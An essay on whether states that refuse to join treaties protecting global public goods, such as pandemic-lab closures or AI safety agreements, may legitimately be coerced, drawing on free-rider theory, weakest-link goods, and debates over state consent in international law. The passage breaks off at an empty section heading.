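# Whether States That Refuse to Join Can Legitimately Be Coerced to Protect a Global Public Good

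## The question and the kinds of state that stay outside

Some benefits, such as a stable climate or the absence of a deadly disease, reach every country whether or not it helps provide them. Governments usually protect these benefits through treaties, which states join only by consent. Political philosophers and international lawyers disagree about what members may do to a state that declines to join, including whether they may force it to help.

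Suppose that laboratories in a dozen countries alter viruses to spread more easily, to learn how pandemics start. An escape from any one of them could kill people everywhere. Nearly every government ratifies a treaty to close these laboratories and pay for inspectors. One government refuses to join and keeps its laboratories open. It has not broken a promise, because it never agreed to the treaty. The members could tolerate this, or they could cut off its trade, stop ships carrying equipment to its laboratories, or attack the laboratories themselves.

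Another government might stay outside the same treaty only because it will not pay its share of the inspectors' wages. It has no such laboratories and never wanted any. Its refusal is just as lawful, but hardly anyone would bomb a country for not paying.

### Global public goods and free riding

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is non-rivalrous if one user's enjoyment leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples of each combination. An oil reserve that crosses a border is a private good, with neither property. A satellite network is a club good, whose owner can shut users out, though one more user takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish are a common good, since anyone can catch them and each catch leaves fewer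 for others. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war have both properties. A *global public good* is a benefit that reaches all states, that no one can withhold from any of them, and that one state can enjoy without leaving less for the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists compulsoriness as a further feature of many public goods, meaning that once anyone receives the good, nobody else can avoid receiving it without excessive cost. A state that declines a climate treaty still has to live with the climate that results, so it is hard to infer anything from the fact that it "accepts" the benefit.

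Goods like these are prone to the *free rider problem*. Each member of a group may see that its benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, that it would lose more than it gained by contributing, and that its choice will hardly affect theirs. Each then has a reason to leave the work to the rest. The problem arises whether members contribute by giving something up, such as money for inspectors, or by doing less of something, such as burning coal.

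The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways the problem can end. In the first, enough members contribute to produce the good, and the rest free ride by enjoying it without contributing. In the second, so many hold back that the good is never produced, so nobody can free ride on it. A contributor can object that a free rider has claimed a privilege that depends on others not claiming it too, but where nobody has contributed, nobody is in a position to make that objection.

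### What a treaty can demand of a state outside it

Inside a country, the government deals with free riders by taxing them. No body has that general power over states. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, describes a legal order with no central legislature or enforcement agency and no courts with compulsory jurisdiction. Most of its rules come from *state consent*, a state's agreement to be bound by a rule. A state normally consents to a treaty by ratifying it, and its delegation's signature on the final text does not commit it. The United States, for example, took part in negotiating the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, but then declined to ratify it.

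The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty about treaties, uses the term "third State" for a state that is not a party to a given treaty. Under Article 34, which Pavel quotes, a treaty cannot give a third State duties or rights without its consent. Defenders of the rule value it because it protects sovereignty and gives effect to what states want, and some add that it helps weak states resist strong ones.

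The rule has exceptions. States can acquire obligations without agreeing to them under the United Nations Charter, through decisions of the UN Security Council, and through customary law, the unwritten rules that develop from states' general practice. A few norms, known as *jus cogens*, hold for everyone and override any treaty that conflicts with them. Pavel thinks unlimited freedom to refuse undermines the sovereignty it should protect, but she still describes consent as the main way states come under international rules.

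The members also cannot use armed force to obtain the consent that Article 34 requires. Article 52 of the Convention, as reprinted by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states, voids any treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the Charter. The article does not mention trade or finance, so it leaves open how much economic pressure others can put on a state before its agreement stops counting as consent.

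So the virus treaty by itself places no legal obligation on the government that stayed out. This leaves open what that government owes morally and what its neighbours may do in response.

### Duty, enforcement and the right enforcer

People arguing about outsiders often conflate three questions: whether an outsider has a duty to help protect the good, whether anyone may enforce that duty if it exists, and, if so, who may.

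Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Many duties are real, yet no one may enforce them. A man who forgets his brother's kindness behaves badly, but no one may fine him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a village that needs a fence against tigers. Every household will be safer behind the fence, the burden is small, and a villager who refuses to collect wood is being unreasonable, but that alone does not entitle the others to force him. Perhaps they should build the fence anyway and think less of him. To justify force, they must also show that the fence matters enough and that they cannot reasonably expect to get it built without threatening penalties.

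*Coercion* here means using force, or the threat of penalties, to make an agent act on another's judgment instead of its own. A blockade is coercion and a payment for joining normally is not, although whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what the target could rightly expect beforehand.

Who may enforce a duty is a question of *legitimacy*, which is an institution's moral permission to make rules and penalize violations, together with a claim that others not obstruct it. Even if the government with the open laboratories has a duty to close them, and someone may enforce that duty, it matters whether the enforcer is the Security Council, the assembly of treaty members, or a single rival with secret laboratories of its own.

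### Free riders and objectors

A *holdout* is any state that declines to join an agreement, whatever its reason. A *free rider* is a holdout that values the good and receives it through others' efforts but contributes nothing. An *objector* sincerely judges that the good, or the terms on offer, is not worth the burden. An *endangering state* is one whose conduct puts others at risk or can destroy the good.

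These labels overlap. Free riders and objectors differ in what they want, but a state counts as endangering because of what it does to others, so an objector can also be a danger. The government with the virus laboratories, for example, may honestly believe that its research will save more lives than it risks.

A numerical example shows how a free rider differs from an objector. Ten states can each contribute to a shared good. A state that contributes gives up 3 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If one holds out, it gains 9, while each of the others has a net gain of 6. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 2 if it doesn't contribute, because it saves 3 and loses only the 1 that its own contribution would have returned to it. If all ten act on this, they all get 0.

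Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does best by not cooperating, but when none cooperate, all do worse than if everyone had. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, calls decentralisation "fatal to the collective good" when the parties meet only once and there is no authority above them. States meet repeatedly, which improves the odds of cooperation.

The lone holdout in this example is a free rider in the full sense. It would rather have every state contribute, itself included, than none (7 against 0), but it most prefers that the others contribute while it does not (9). Its refusal lowers each other state's payoff by 1, but they remain far better off than they would be with no scheme, and the good survives.

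Now suppose that each contribution is worth only 0.2 to one of the ten states. If this state joins and all ten contribute, it receives 2 and pays 3, a net loss of 1. If it stays out, it still receives 1.8 from the other nine, because it cannot refuse the benefit. An observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell this state from the free rider, since both benefit and pay nothing. Yet a free rider made to pay ends up with 7, much better off than with no scheme, while this objector, made to pay, ends up at minus 1, worse off than with no scheme.

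The philosopher David Schmidtz called such parties "honest holdouts" in *The Limits of Government* (1991), a book about the claim that the need for public goods justifies the state. The claim is attractive because the state would only be making people do what they already want done but cannot manage alone. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the book, explains that the claim loses this appeal when there are honest holdouts, because coercion then makes some people pay for other people's projects. *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods* draws on Schmidtz to warn that public provision, even where it would be more efficient than a market, imposes costs on honest holdouts as well as free riders.

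Some parties may even think the good is harmful. Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, gives the example of a public park, which is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies. He argues that when enough people feel that way, providing the good looks less like mutual benefit and more like redistribution. The disagreement between states is often about the terms on which the good is provided. Blomquist and colleagues report that developing countries worry safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) could slow their access to AI's economic benefits, much as they once feared that emissions limits would hold back their industry.

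Schmidtz thought that coercion is often unnecessary. If everyone wants the good, its sponsors can offer a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. A state in the ten-state example would then face a choice between 7 and 0, and would sign. If there are honest holdouts, sponsors who can recognise them can leave them out and require unanimity among the rest. Coercion looks necessary only when there are honest holdouts whom nobody can identify, and it would then use some parties as a means to the ends of others.

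The reviewer points out a weakness after a first refusal, when sponsors who fail to get ten signatures may come back with a contract for nine. In the example, each of the nine would still gain 6, so they have good reason to go ahead, and a free rider has good reason to pose as an objector and wait for its gain of 9. Anomaly thinks that distinguishing free riders from real objectors becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, when the good is global, as with the protection of the ozone layer.

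An argument that justifies pressure on a free rider can therefore fail against an objector. The free rider wants the good and gets it, so it is fair to say that it should contribute like everyone else. The objector can answer that it never thought the good was worth that contribution. Coercing the objector requires a reason that does not depend on the benefit it receives, such as the safety of other people.

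### When one refusal destroys the good

In the ten-state example, the total supply is the sum of the members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed this of all public goods, and that other rules matter in practice. Under a weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution, as with a dyke that protects nobody once one farmer leaves a gap. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, similarly sorts global public goods into those that depend on the combined efforts of all states, those that depend on the states that contribute least, and those that a single best effort can supply. He treats mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do, as a further problem.

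The effect of a state's refusal depends on how countries' contributions combine to produce the good. Monaco's emissions make no noticeable difference to the climate, but a single country that lets polio circulate can prevent the worldwide eradication of the disease. For a best-shot good, such as the deflection of an asteroid, one capable state can act alone, and the only reason to press the others is to share the cost.

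Another example also has ten states, but with a weakest-link good. The good is worth 10 to each state if all ten refrain from some activity, and refraining costs each state 3. If any state goes ahead with the activity, all ten lose the good.

| | Each state, if all ten take part | The lone holdout | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed good | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Weakest-link good | 7 | 0, plus any private gain | −3 |

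The lone refuser saves its contribution of 3 but loses the benefit of 10, so it is left with only what the activity itself brings in. It comes out ahead only if it expects that private gain to exceed 7. If it expects 8, refusing improves its own position by 1 and deprives each of the other nine states of 10, after each has contributed 3. Such a state is destroying the good rather than free riding on it. The others' complaint is about the harm it has done them, which a demand that it contribute its fair share would not capture.

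Even a state with no private gain from refusing will refuse if it thinks another state will, because it would then lose 3 by refraining and get nothing in return. With these numbers, refraining is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others refrain is above 30 percent. If each of the nine decides independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to refrain for the joint chance to get that high. Schmidtz called this the assurance problem and distinguished it from free riding. A state that refuses out of this fear needs evidence that the others will comply, which a threat against it would not provide.

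People in experiments behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their results strongly confirmed this. But the players moved in sequence, which reduces the fear of contributing alone, and governments may face far larger private gains than any experiment offers.

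Models of competition over AI suggest when a private gain would be large enough to keep a state outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state deciding whether to enter a treaty that restrains AI development. The state will stay out if it is likely enough to win the race, values victory highly enough and sees little danger of catastrophe. All three conditions matter, so with plausible parameter values even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may do better inside the treaty. A state that is behind can also offer concessions to bring the leader in.

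*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how a developer can weigh its own risk correctly and still endanger others. Two developers compete for a winner-takes-all prize. Let I be the cost of investment, D the loss each would suffer from ruin, and π the chance that deployment goes safely. The leader deploys once the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The threshold should count both developers' losses, which would make it (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1, D at 50 and π at 0.9, the leader deploys for any prize above about 6.7, although the prize should have to exceed about 12.2. The gap widens if more countries would share in the ruin.

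### Whether AI safety is a weakest-link good

The term "AI safety" covers several kinds of work, which depend on each party's contribution in different ways. Blomquist and colleagues class shared standards for assessing AI systems as a summed effort that needs broad participation, partly because developers may move to countries with lighter rules. They treat basic safeguards and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development in any one place could put everyone at risk. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, would be a best-shot good, because others could adopt it once one party had achieved it.

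In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, the chance of human extinction depends on the world's stock of dangerous capability and its stock of defences. One country's efforts lower that chance for every country, so a country that refuses to join leaves the world less safe than if it had joined, but it doesn't cancel the other countries' efforts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is closer to the weakest-link view, arguing that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit.

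Whether AI safety is a weakest-link good is an empirical question. It depends on how much damage one dangerous system could do while all others are safe, how many states can build such a system, and whether other states' defences would contain it. The answer may also be a matter of degree. Cornes (2007) treats the weakest link and the best shot as extreme cases, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. With a weaker-link good, a low contribution does disproportionate harm but does not reduce the total to its own level. The answer may also differ between holdouts. A state without the chips or engineers to train an advanced system can stay out of an agreement without much reducing anyone's safety, at least until developers start moving there.

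## Consent as the source of a state's obligations

A government that keeps its virus laboratories open, and has not joined a treaty to close them, can tell its neighbours that it never agreed to do so. This relies on *voluntarism*, the view that a state has only the obligations it has accepted. If voluntarism is true morally as well as legally, the government has no duty for its neighbours to enforce, however much good the treaty would do.

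### The judgments behind the view

Voluntarism grew out of a comparison with private law. As Besson explains in *Consenting to International Law*, lawyers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries thought of treaties as contracts that states were free to enter, just as private persons are. This left unexplained how a treaty could bind a sovereign state if such a state answers to nobody.

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), held that a state exercises its sovereignty when it binds itself by treaty. Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to ships of countries with which it was at peace. The judges ruled against Germany. They reasoned that it had not given up its sovereignty by accepting this duty, because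 "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of state sovereignty".

That same year, the League of Nations asked the court for an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. Soviet Russia was not a League member and refused to take part. The court declined to give an opinion because no state has to submit its disputes to a tribunal unless it agrees to. Romano (2007) counts the need for the defendant's consent among the most notable differences between international and domestic law.

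The most famous statement of voluntarism is the Permanent Court of International Justice's judgment in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey because no rule prohibited it. The majority reasoned that the rules that bind states "emanate from their own free will", so restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. They counted generally accepted usages, as well as treaties, as expressions of that will. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ took the same approach to weapons, holding that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless that state has accepted one.

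### Why a refusal might deserve respect

A state has no feelings or dignity of its own, so if overriding its refusal wrongs anyone, it wrongs the people who live there. According to Pavel, a state's consent matters because its people govern themselves. Citizens authorise their state's laws, directly or indirectly, and outsiders who impose a rule take that decision away from them. If a country's voters have elected a parliament that funds virus research, a foreign majority that closes the laboratories overrules those voters. But people across the border govern themselves too, and an escaped virus would reach them though they had no vote on the research.

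Requiring consent also expresses the equality of states. Neither India nor Iceland has the authority to legislate for the other, and a rule that each must agree preserves this regardless of their size. But equality may not require unanimity, since an assembly in which every state has one vote also treats states equally.

Small countries have a more practical reason to insist on consent. Besson's *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016) says that requiring equal consent helps weak states resist domination by strong ones. A country that would lose a war or a trade dispute can still refuse to sign a treaty.

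The last reason is a bar on paternalism. Other states may not impose a good treaty on a country for its own people's benefit, even if refusing it may make them worse off, because their government is presumed to be the better judge of their interests. This reason covers only refusals that harm the refusing state's own people. A country that declines free tetanus vaccine endangers only its own citizens, since tetanus does not pass from person to person, but declining polio vaccine can also endanger other countries because polio can spread across borders. Pavel argues that the objection to paternalism no longer applies once a rule restrains conduct that harms others. These reasons are therefore much stronger for a state whose refusal does others little harm than for one whose refusal endangers them.

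### Lister's and Besson's defences

Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, gives consent a limited but important role. He accepts that peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), which bind everyone, can be enforced without consent, provided the list stays narrow. For much of the rest of international law, he draws on John Locke's social contract, in which government gets its authority from the agreement of the governed. Locke's theory is hard to apply within a state because hardly any government has asked its citizens whether they agree. But there are only about 200 states, and they routinely sign and refuse treaties. Lister concludes that actual consent between states is both possible and appropriate.

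On this view, the treaty does not bind the government with the laboratories unless its research breaches a peremptory norm, and none of the usual examples (genocide, slavery, torture, aggression) is very close to that research. Lister does limit the freedom to leave. According to Pavel, he would make a state wait six months to a year before its withdrawal from a court's jurisdiction takes effect, so that it cannot withdraw just before breaking the rules. Pavel replies that governments can plan their violations further ahead than that.

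Besson keeps the requirement of consent but rejects the usual reason for it. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, she points out that people can consent to do wrong, so consent alone cannot explain why anyone ought to obey a law. For her, international law has authority when following it helps states and individuals do what they already have reason to do, mainly by coordinating them where they must act together but reasonably disagree about how. She treats the requirement of consent as an exception to this authority, because sometimes it matters more that a people decides for itself than that it decides well. A democracy that has refused an otherwise legitimate rule therefore has no moral duty to follow it.

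The losing minority in a democracy has to obey without consenting. Besson argues that states are different, because citizens of one country are equals with comparable stakes in its decisions, and no worldwide public of that kind exists yet. People influence international rules through their own states.

Under Besson's conditions, a state cannot use the exception against basic political equality or absolute human rights, its consent must be free, fair and informed, and only democracies may claim the exception. The last condition troubles her most because of a dilemma she describes in *Law Beyond the State* (Besson, 2017). If every state may refuse, authoritarian governments can hold democracies back, but if only democracies may refuse, people living under authoritarian rule lose equal standing. She chooses the second option as the less objectionable.

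Applied to the virus treaty, this has the strange result that a dictatorship could not validly object that it never agreed, while a democracy with the same laboratories and viruses could, even though both would endanger their neighbours equally. Besson's exclusion of absolute human rights might remove this difference, but only if exposing foreigners to a deadly virus counts as violating those rights.

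### Consent that nobody expressed

Lister's defence relies on what states have actually agreed to, but other writers have stretched consent to cover rules that no government ever signed. Follesdal's *The Significance of State Consent* cites the Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez, who in 1612 explained custom by *tacit consent*, meaning agreement that a state gives by going along with a practice. Similarly, if a chairwoman asks whether anyone objects to ending the meeting and nobody speaks, those present have agreed by staying silent, because they knew what their silence would mean and could have objected without losing anything.

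States are seldom in that position. Follesdal asks who decides what a silent state has agreed to, and how anyone could tell its consent from habit, or from submission when the alternative is destruction. If objecting would have been useless or ruinous for a state, its silence is very weak evidence that it consented.

*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement a state would give if it judged its situation well. Follesdal allows that this can identify good reasons for a state to comply, but it does not explain why the rule has authority over that state, or why this rule binds it rather than another that would work equally well. Suppose a climate treaty could divide costs equally or by wealth, and either scheme would leave every state better off than no treaty. Each state has reason to accept either, so its hypothetical consent cannot settle which share it owes. The objector in the earlier example,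 which ends up at minus 1 if it joins, would not agree even hypothetically. Where a state would agree, the justification comes from the scheme's benefit or fairness rather than from consent, which the state has not actually given.

### Whose consent, and under what pressure

Even a signed treaty may lack the consent of a state's citizens. If a treaty binds because the government speaks for its citizens, a dictator's signature should bind nobody. Follesdal calls an authoritarian government's claim to act on its citizens' behalf "blatantly false" when nothing links its decisions to their preferences. Yet there are strong reasons to hold authoritarian states to their treaties on piracy, climate change and human rights. Either something other than the citizens' will makes those treaties binding, or many of them do not bind.

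A refusal or withdrawal raises the same doubt. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court while the court was looking into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's anti-drug campaign, in which thousands of people died. Pavel treats the withdrawal as protecting political leaders at the expense of the citizens in whose name they exercise sovereignty. The withdrawal did not shield Duterte, because the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. The authorities arrested him in March 2025 and handed him over to the court.

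The other doubt concerns the alternatives a state has to consenting. Pavel reports that Brazil, India and other countries faced threats of reduced access to American markets if they did not accept new intellectual property rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States also threatened to withdraw aid from countries reluctant to promise not to hand over its officials and soldiers to the International Criminal Court. The law allows much pressure of this kind, and even some force. Follesdal notes that a peace treaty can bind an aggressor that signed only under threats made in accordance with the UN Charter. In the *Wimbledon* case, the judges called Germany's commitment an exercise of its sovereignty, although it was part of a treaty that the victors had dictated to Germany after its defeat.

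Voluntarists face a problem whether or not economic threats invalidate consent. If such threats do invalidate it, many existing treaties lose their force. If they do not, the neighbours can restrict the holdout's trade until it ratifies, and voluntarists must treat the ratification as a free decision. To say how much pressure is too much, voluntarists need an account of what states may do to one another that does not itself rest on consent.

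### Why consent binds at all

The usual explanation for why a state must keep a treaty it has consented to is *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that parties must keep their agreements. States wrote this rule into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the Convention cannot be what makes consent binding. Several states never joined it, as Follesdal observes. Joining could bind the others only if consent already had the power to bind. In the Convention's preamble, which Craven quotes in *The Ends of Consent*, the parties describe the rule, along with free consent and good faith, as "universally recognized", so they took it to exist before they signed.

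The regress refutes the strictest form of voluntarism, since at least one obligation must come from something other than consent. Consent can still matter, because a promise can create a real duty even though nobody ever promised to keep promises.

Follesdal's own explanation is a principle of non-manipulation, which forbids harming others after deliberately encouraging them to form reasonable expectations about one's conduct. Ratifying a treaty clearly encourages such expectations, and he thinks the same principle can help explain why some unwritten rules bind. Applied to outsiders, it would distinguish between two governments that the law of treaties treats alike. One refused the virus treaty from the start and misled nobody. The other announced that it would close its laboratories, waited for its neighbours to close theirs, and then declined to ratify. Under the principle, the second government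 has wronged its neighbours even though it never consented to the treaty, but they have no complaint against the first.

### Obligations that already bind without specific consent

Scholars disagree even about how often international law imposes obligations on states without their consent. Besson maintains that in practice it never does, while Follesdal thinks it does so often that consent looks like the exception. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as consent.

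Customary law is the largest body of disputed cases. It includes the immunity of foreign heads of state and the ban on returning refugees to persecution. A practice counts as custom only if states accept it as law. Voluntarists explain custom as tacit consent and point to the *persistent objector* rule, under which a custom does not bind a state that openly and consistently opposed it while it was forming. Besson concludes that a state always has a way to withhold its consent. New states are hard to account for this way. Besson says they can object too, but a state founded in 1990 could hardly have objected to a custom that took shape in 1950.

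A treaty rule can also bind states that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands wanted the ICJ to divide the seabed by the equidistance principle, a rule in a 1958 convention that West Germany had not ratified. The court refused because the convention had been in force only since 1964 and too few states had ratified it. But it accepted that a treaty rule could become custom if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects.

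Peremptory norms are harder for voluntarists to explain. Besson replies that these norms are stronger than other rules but arise, like them, from treaties and custom, and so from consent. Guan likewise finds that their binding force still depends largely on state consent, although states describe them in absolute terms. But under the Vienna Convention a norm becomes peremptory when the international community of states "as a whole" accepts it, which does not require every state to accept it. A government that had objected to the ban on slavery at every opportunity would still have no right to permit slavery. Lister exempts these norms from the need for consent, which seems more candid but gives up the claim that all obligations come from consent.

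The voluntarist has a better explanation for obligations under the UN Charter. By ratifying it, members agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including ones they oppose. The Council referred Sudan to the International Criminal Court, whose statute Sudan had not ratified, using a power that Sudan had accepted by joining the UN. The explanation weakens the further the Council's decisions go beyond what members foresaw, as when it makes general rules for all states. It also does not cover Article 2(6) of the Charter, which directs the UN to ensure that non-members respect the UN's principles as far as peace requires.

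### Pavel's case against unlimited refusal

Critics of consent usually object to its results. Guzman argues in *Against Consent* that the world would get better outcomes by relying less on consent. Pavel instead argues that the freedom to refuse makes sovereignty less secure, an objection meant to persuade people who care about sovereignty above all.

Her argument starts from two aspects of sovereignty. A state is sovereign externally when other states do not interfere with it, and internally when it can govern its territory and people. Both depend on what other states do. A government cannot protect its citizens' health if pollution keeps arriving from next door, and its borders mean little if its neighbours do not recognise them. When every state is free to refuse rules, each is exposed to the others' refusals.

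Pavel develops this with Immanuel Kant's account of why people need public authority. Kant imagined individuals who have rights but no common institutions, and Pavel argues that states face the same three problems as those individuals.

- **Indeterminacy.** Everyone interprets their rights differently, and nobody has the standing to settle the matter. Two states may both sincerely claim the same stretch of seabed.
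- **One-sided imposition.** Someone strong enough can enforce their own reading, but has no authority to do so, and the others may resist. In the 1990s Canada excluded certain fishing disputes from the ICJ's jurisdiction, and two days later adopted legislation allowing it to board Spanish and Portuguese boats in international waters.
- **Lack of assurance.** Nobody has reason to respect others' claims without some confidence that the others will reciprocate, much as a state has no reason to refrain alone when the good is a weakest-link one.

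Her best example is Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, which provides for judicial settlement, arbitration or conciliation when parties dispute whether a treaty is valid. China, Russia, Cuba and other states have entered reservations exempting themselves from some of these procedures. A weaker country that says one of them forced it to sign a treaty may then have no impartial body to hear its complaint, so the freedom to opt out of these procedures has made the weaker country's consent less secure.

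Pavel concludes that some rules must bind every state, as the expression of a shared will. Drawing on the philosopher Anna Stilz, she says this will need not be unanimous. Other states may discount a dissenter that is unwilling to help make any common rules, or whose alternative has too few supporters to be workable. She does not think this requires a world state, because treaties on the ozone layer, air routes and the post already work without one.

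She proposes a new Vienna Convention. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, would draft it, and states would negotiate and adopt it. It would set out states' rights and their duties to submit disputes to impartial settlement and to contribute resources towards solving collective problems. It would also list areas in which a majority or supermajority decides, and she suggests the global commons, climate change, the use of force, compulsory judicial settlement, and the protection of people from the most serious abuses. Individual consent would still govern ordinary agreements, such as those on a shared river or border.

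Pavel answers three objections. The first is that the change is too radical. She replies that international law has changed as much before, for instance between 1945 and 1949, and that the WTO's founders introduced compulsory dispute settlement where the earlier trade regime had relied on consent. The second concerns weak states. She replies that consent protects them poorly, as the trade threats show, and that the principle that each state's consent counts equally cannot itself come from consent. The third is that majority voting protects a state's autonomy less than a veto does. She agrees that it would if states had no secure basic rights, just as majority rule is dangerous in a country without constitutional rights, so she also wants the declaration of rights.

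The argument is strongest for rules that sovereignty depends on, such as respect for borders and impartial judges, and weaker when she extends it to contributions. A government that refuses to pay its share of the inspectors' wages does not change its neighbours' borders or institutions, so its duty to pay needs a justification other than the security of sovereignty. Her examples of majority rule also give her argument less support than it needs. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can take decisions by a two-thirds vote, but those decisions bind only states that joined. The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time, as Norway did with the ban on commercial whaling.

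Kant's second problem also limits what the neighbours may do. If no state may impose its own reading of everyone's rights, a dozen states with a treaty may not do so either. Pavel says explicitly that a small group cannot create the shared scheme.

### From signatories to everyone

Pavel's new convention would at first bind only the states that sign it, which raises no problem of consent. After enough time has passed and enough states have joined, she expects its rules to become customary law and bind all states. Whether that would be compatible with consent depends on how the law treats a state that objects throughout.

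If the persistent objector rule survives, a state that has refused at every stage remains free of the custom, and the proposal has brought in hesitant and inattentive states but not determined holdouts. If the rule does not survive, the custom binds that state too, and it would be absurd to call its refusal tacit consent. The justification would have to be Pavel's Kantian argument that sovereign states need common rules, which, if sound, already applied on the day the first states signed.

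The waiting period may still serve a purpose. A rule that 150 states have followed for twenty years is much harder to dismiss as the project of a small group, and the holdout has had time to object, propose changes and see whether the others comply. This largely answers Kant's worries about one-sided imposition and assurance, but the holdout still has not consented.

Accepting majority voting is a larger step than accepting an ordinary custom. The content of an ordinary custom, such as the immunity of ambassadors, is already known, so a state can see what it is accepting. A custom of letting majorities decide on climate change or the use of force would commit outsiders to rules nobody has written yet.

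If, under the test from the North Sea cases, a rule cannot become custom until the states it specially affects follow it, a treaty on dangerous laboratories will also have trouble binding outsiders as long as the countries with the most laboratories stay out. Custom would then bind the holdouts that matter least, and for the others Pavel's proposal only postpones the problem of consent.

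## The argument that requiring consent blocks solutions

Pavel objects that unlimited refusal makes sovereignty less secure. Guzman accepts that consent protects states from harmful rules, and that unanimous agreement is about the best evidence anyone can have that a rule will do more good than harm. But he objects that requiring consent also blocks too many rules that would have been worth having.

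### Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks improvements

An agreement can change both how much states gain in total and how they divide the gain. Guzman's example is a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. Stricter controls would cost the polluter less than the two countries together would gain. But the polluter would bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit, so it refuses.

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. They call it a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement* if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so.

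A government acting in its country's interests will not agree to a rule that leaves the country worse off. Requiring consent therefore allows Pareto improvements but blocks many Kaldor-Hicks improvements, such as the pollution controls, unless the winners can buy the losers' agreement. Guzman argues that they often cannot, and concludes that some rules should bind states that have not accepted them.

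### Why side payments fail

Suppose a proposed rule would give nine states a gain of 10 each and cost a tenth state 5, for a net gain of 85. If the nine together pay the tenth state 6, it ends up 1 ahead and each of the nine still gains about 9.3, so all ten should agree.

But the tenth state has no reason to settle for 6. The nine would rather pay any sum below 90 than lose the rule, so the price could fall anywhere between 5 and 90. If the tenth state holds out for half of the net gain, it collects 47.5. After covering its loss of 5, it is 42.5 better off, while each of the others gains about 4.7.

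The nine also have to rely on the tenth state's own report of its loss, which it can claim is 30. Other states may see that objectors get paid and start objecting too. And each of the nine would prefer that the other eight fund the payment, so free riding returns when they try to collect the money.

Guzman attributes such failures to transaction costs, the costs of reaching and carrying out a deal. He cites the economist Ronald Coase to argue that a unanimity rule does no damage if these costs are low enough, and adds that they rise with the number of parties. After the Second World War, 23 states negotiated the original world trade agreement. More than 150 took part in the Doha round, which began in 2001, and when Guzman wrote a decade later, they had found no exchange of concessions on farming that everyone would accept. Weyl (2010) describes a similar problem for a buyer who needs many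 plots of land, each with a different owner. As the number of owners grows, fully respecting each one's right to refuse eventually ends all trade.

Payment sometimes does work. Developing countries resisted stricter patent and copyright rules until richer countries offered better access to their markets in the same negotiations. But Guzman admits that they may have agreed under threat. The new World Trade Organization replaced the old trading system, so a country that refused the rules would have lost the trading rights it already had. He compares this tactic to a thief's offer of "your money or your life". If the threat explains why developing countries signed, their signatures show only that they preferred the deal to exclusion, and they may have been better off before it.

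States have also changed the available options by acting alone. Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast, then 50, then 200, and continued to do so after the International Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 1974. By 1982, 77 states claimed 200-mile zones of some kind, and the fishing powers that had opposed the zones accepted them in a treaty. This worked because a coastal state can keep foreign boats away from its fish, whereas no state can keep others from benefiting from a stable climate.

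A treaty could instead take effect only if every state joins, as in Schmidtz's contracts. Klosko (1992) replies that this rule would give anyone who refused enormous leverage over the rest. Guzman adds that the rule makes a treaty fragile. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of them may have preferred no treaty to joining it. With a unanimity clause, any one of them could have blocked a treaty that Guzman thinks may have greatly reduced the number of nuclear states.

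### What consent does and does not block

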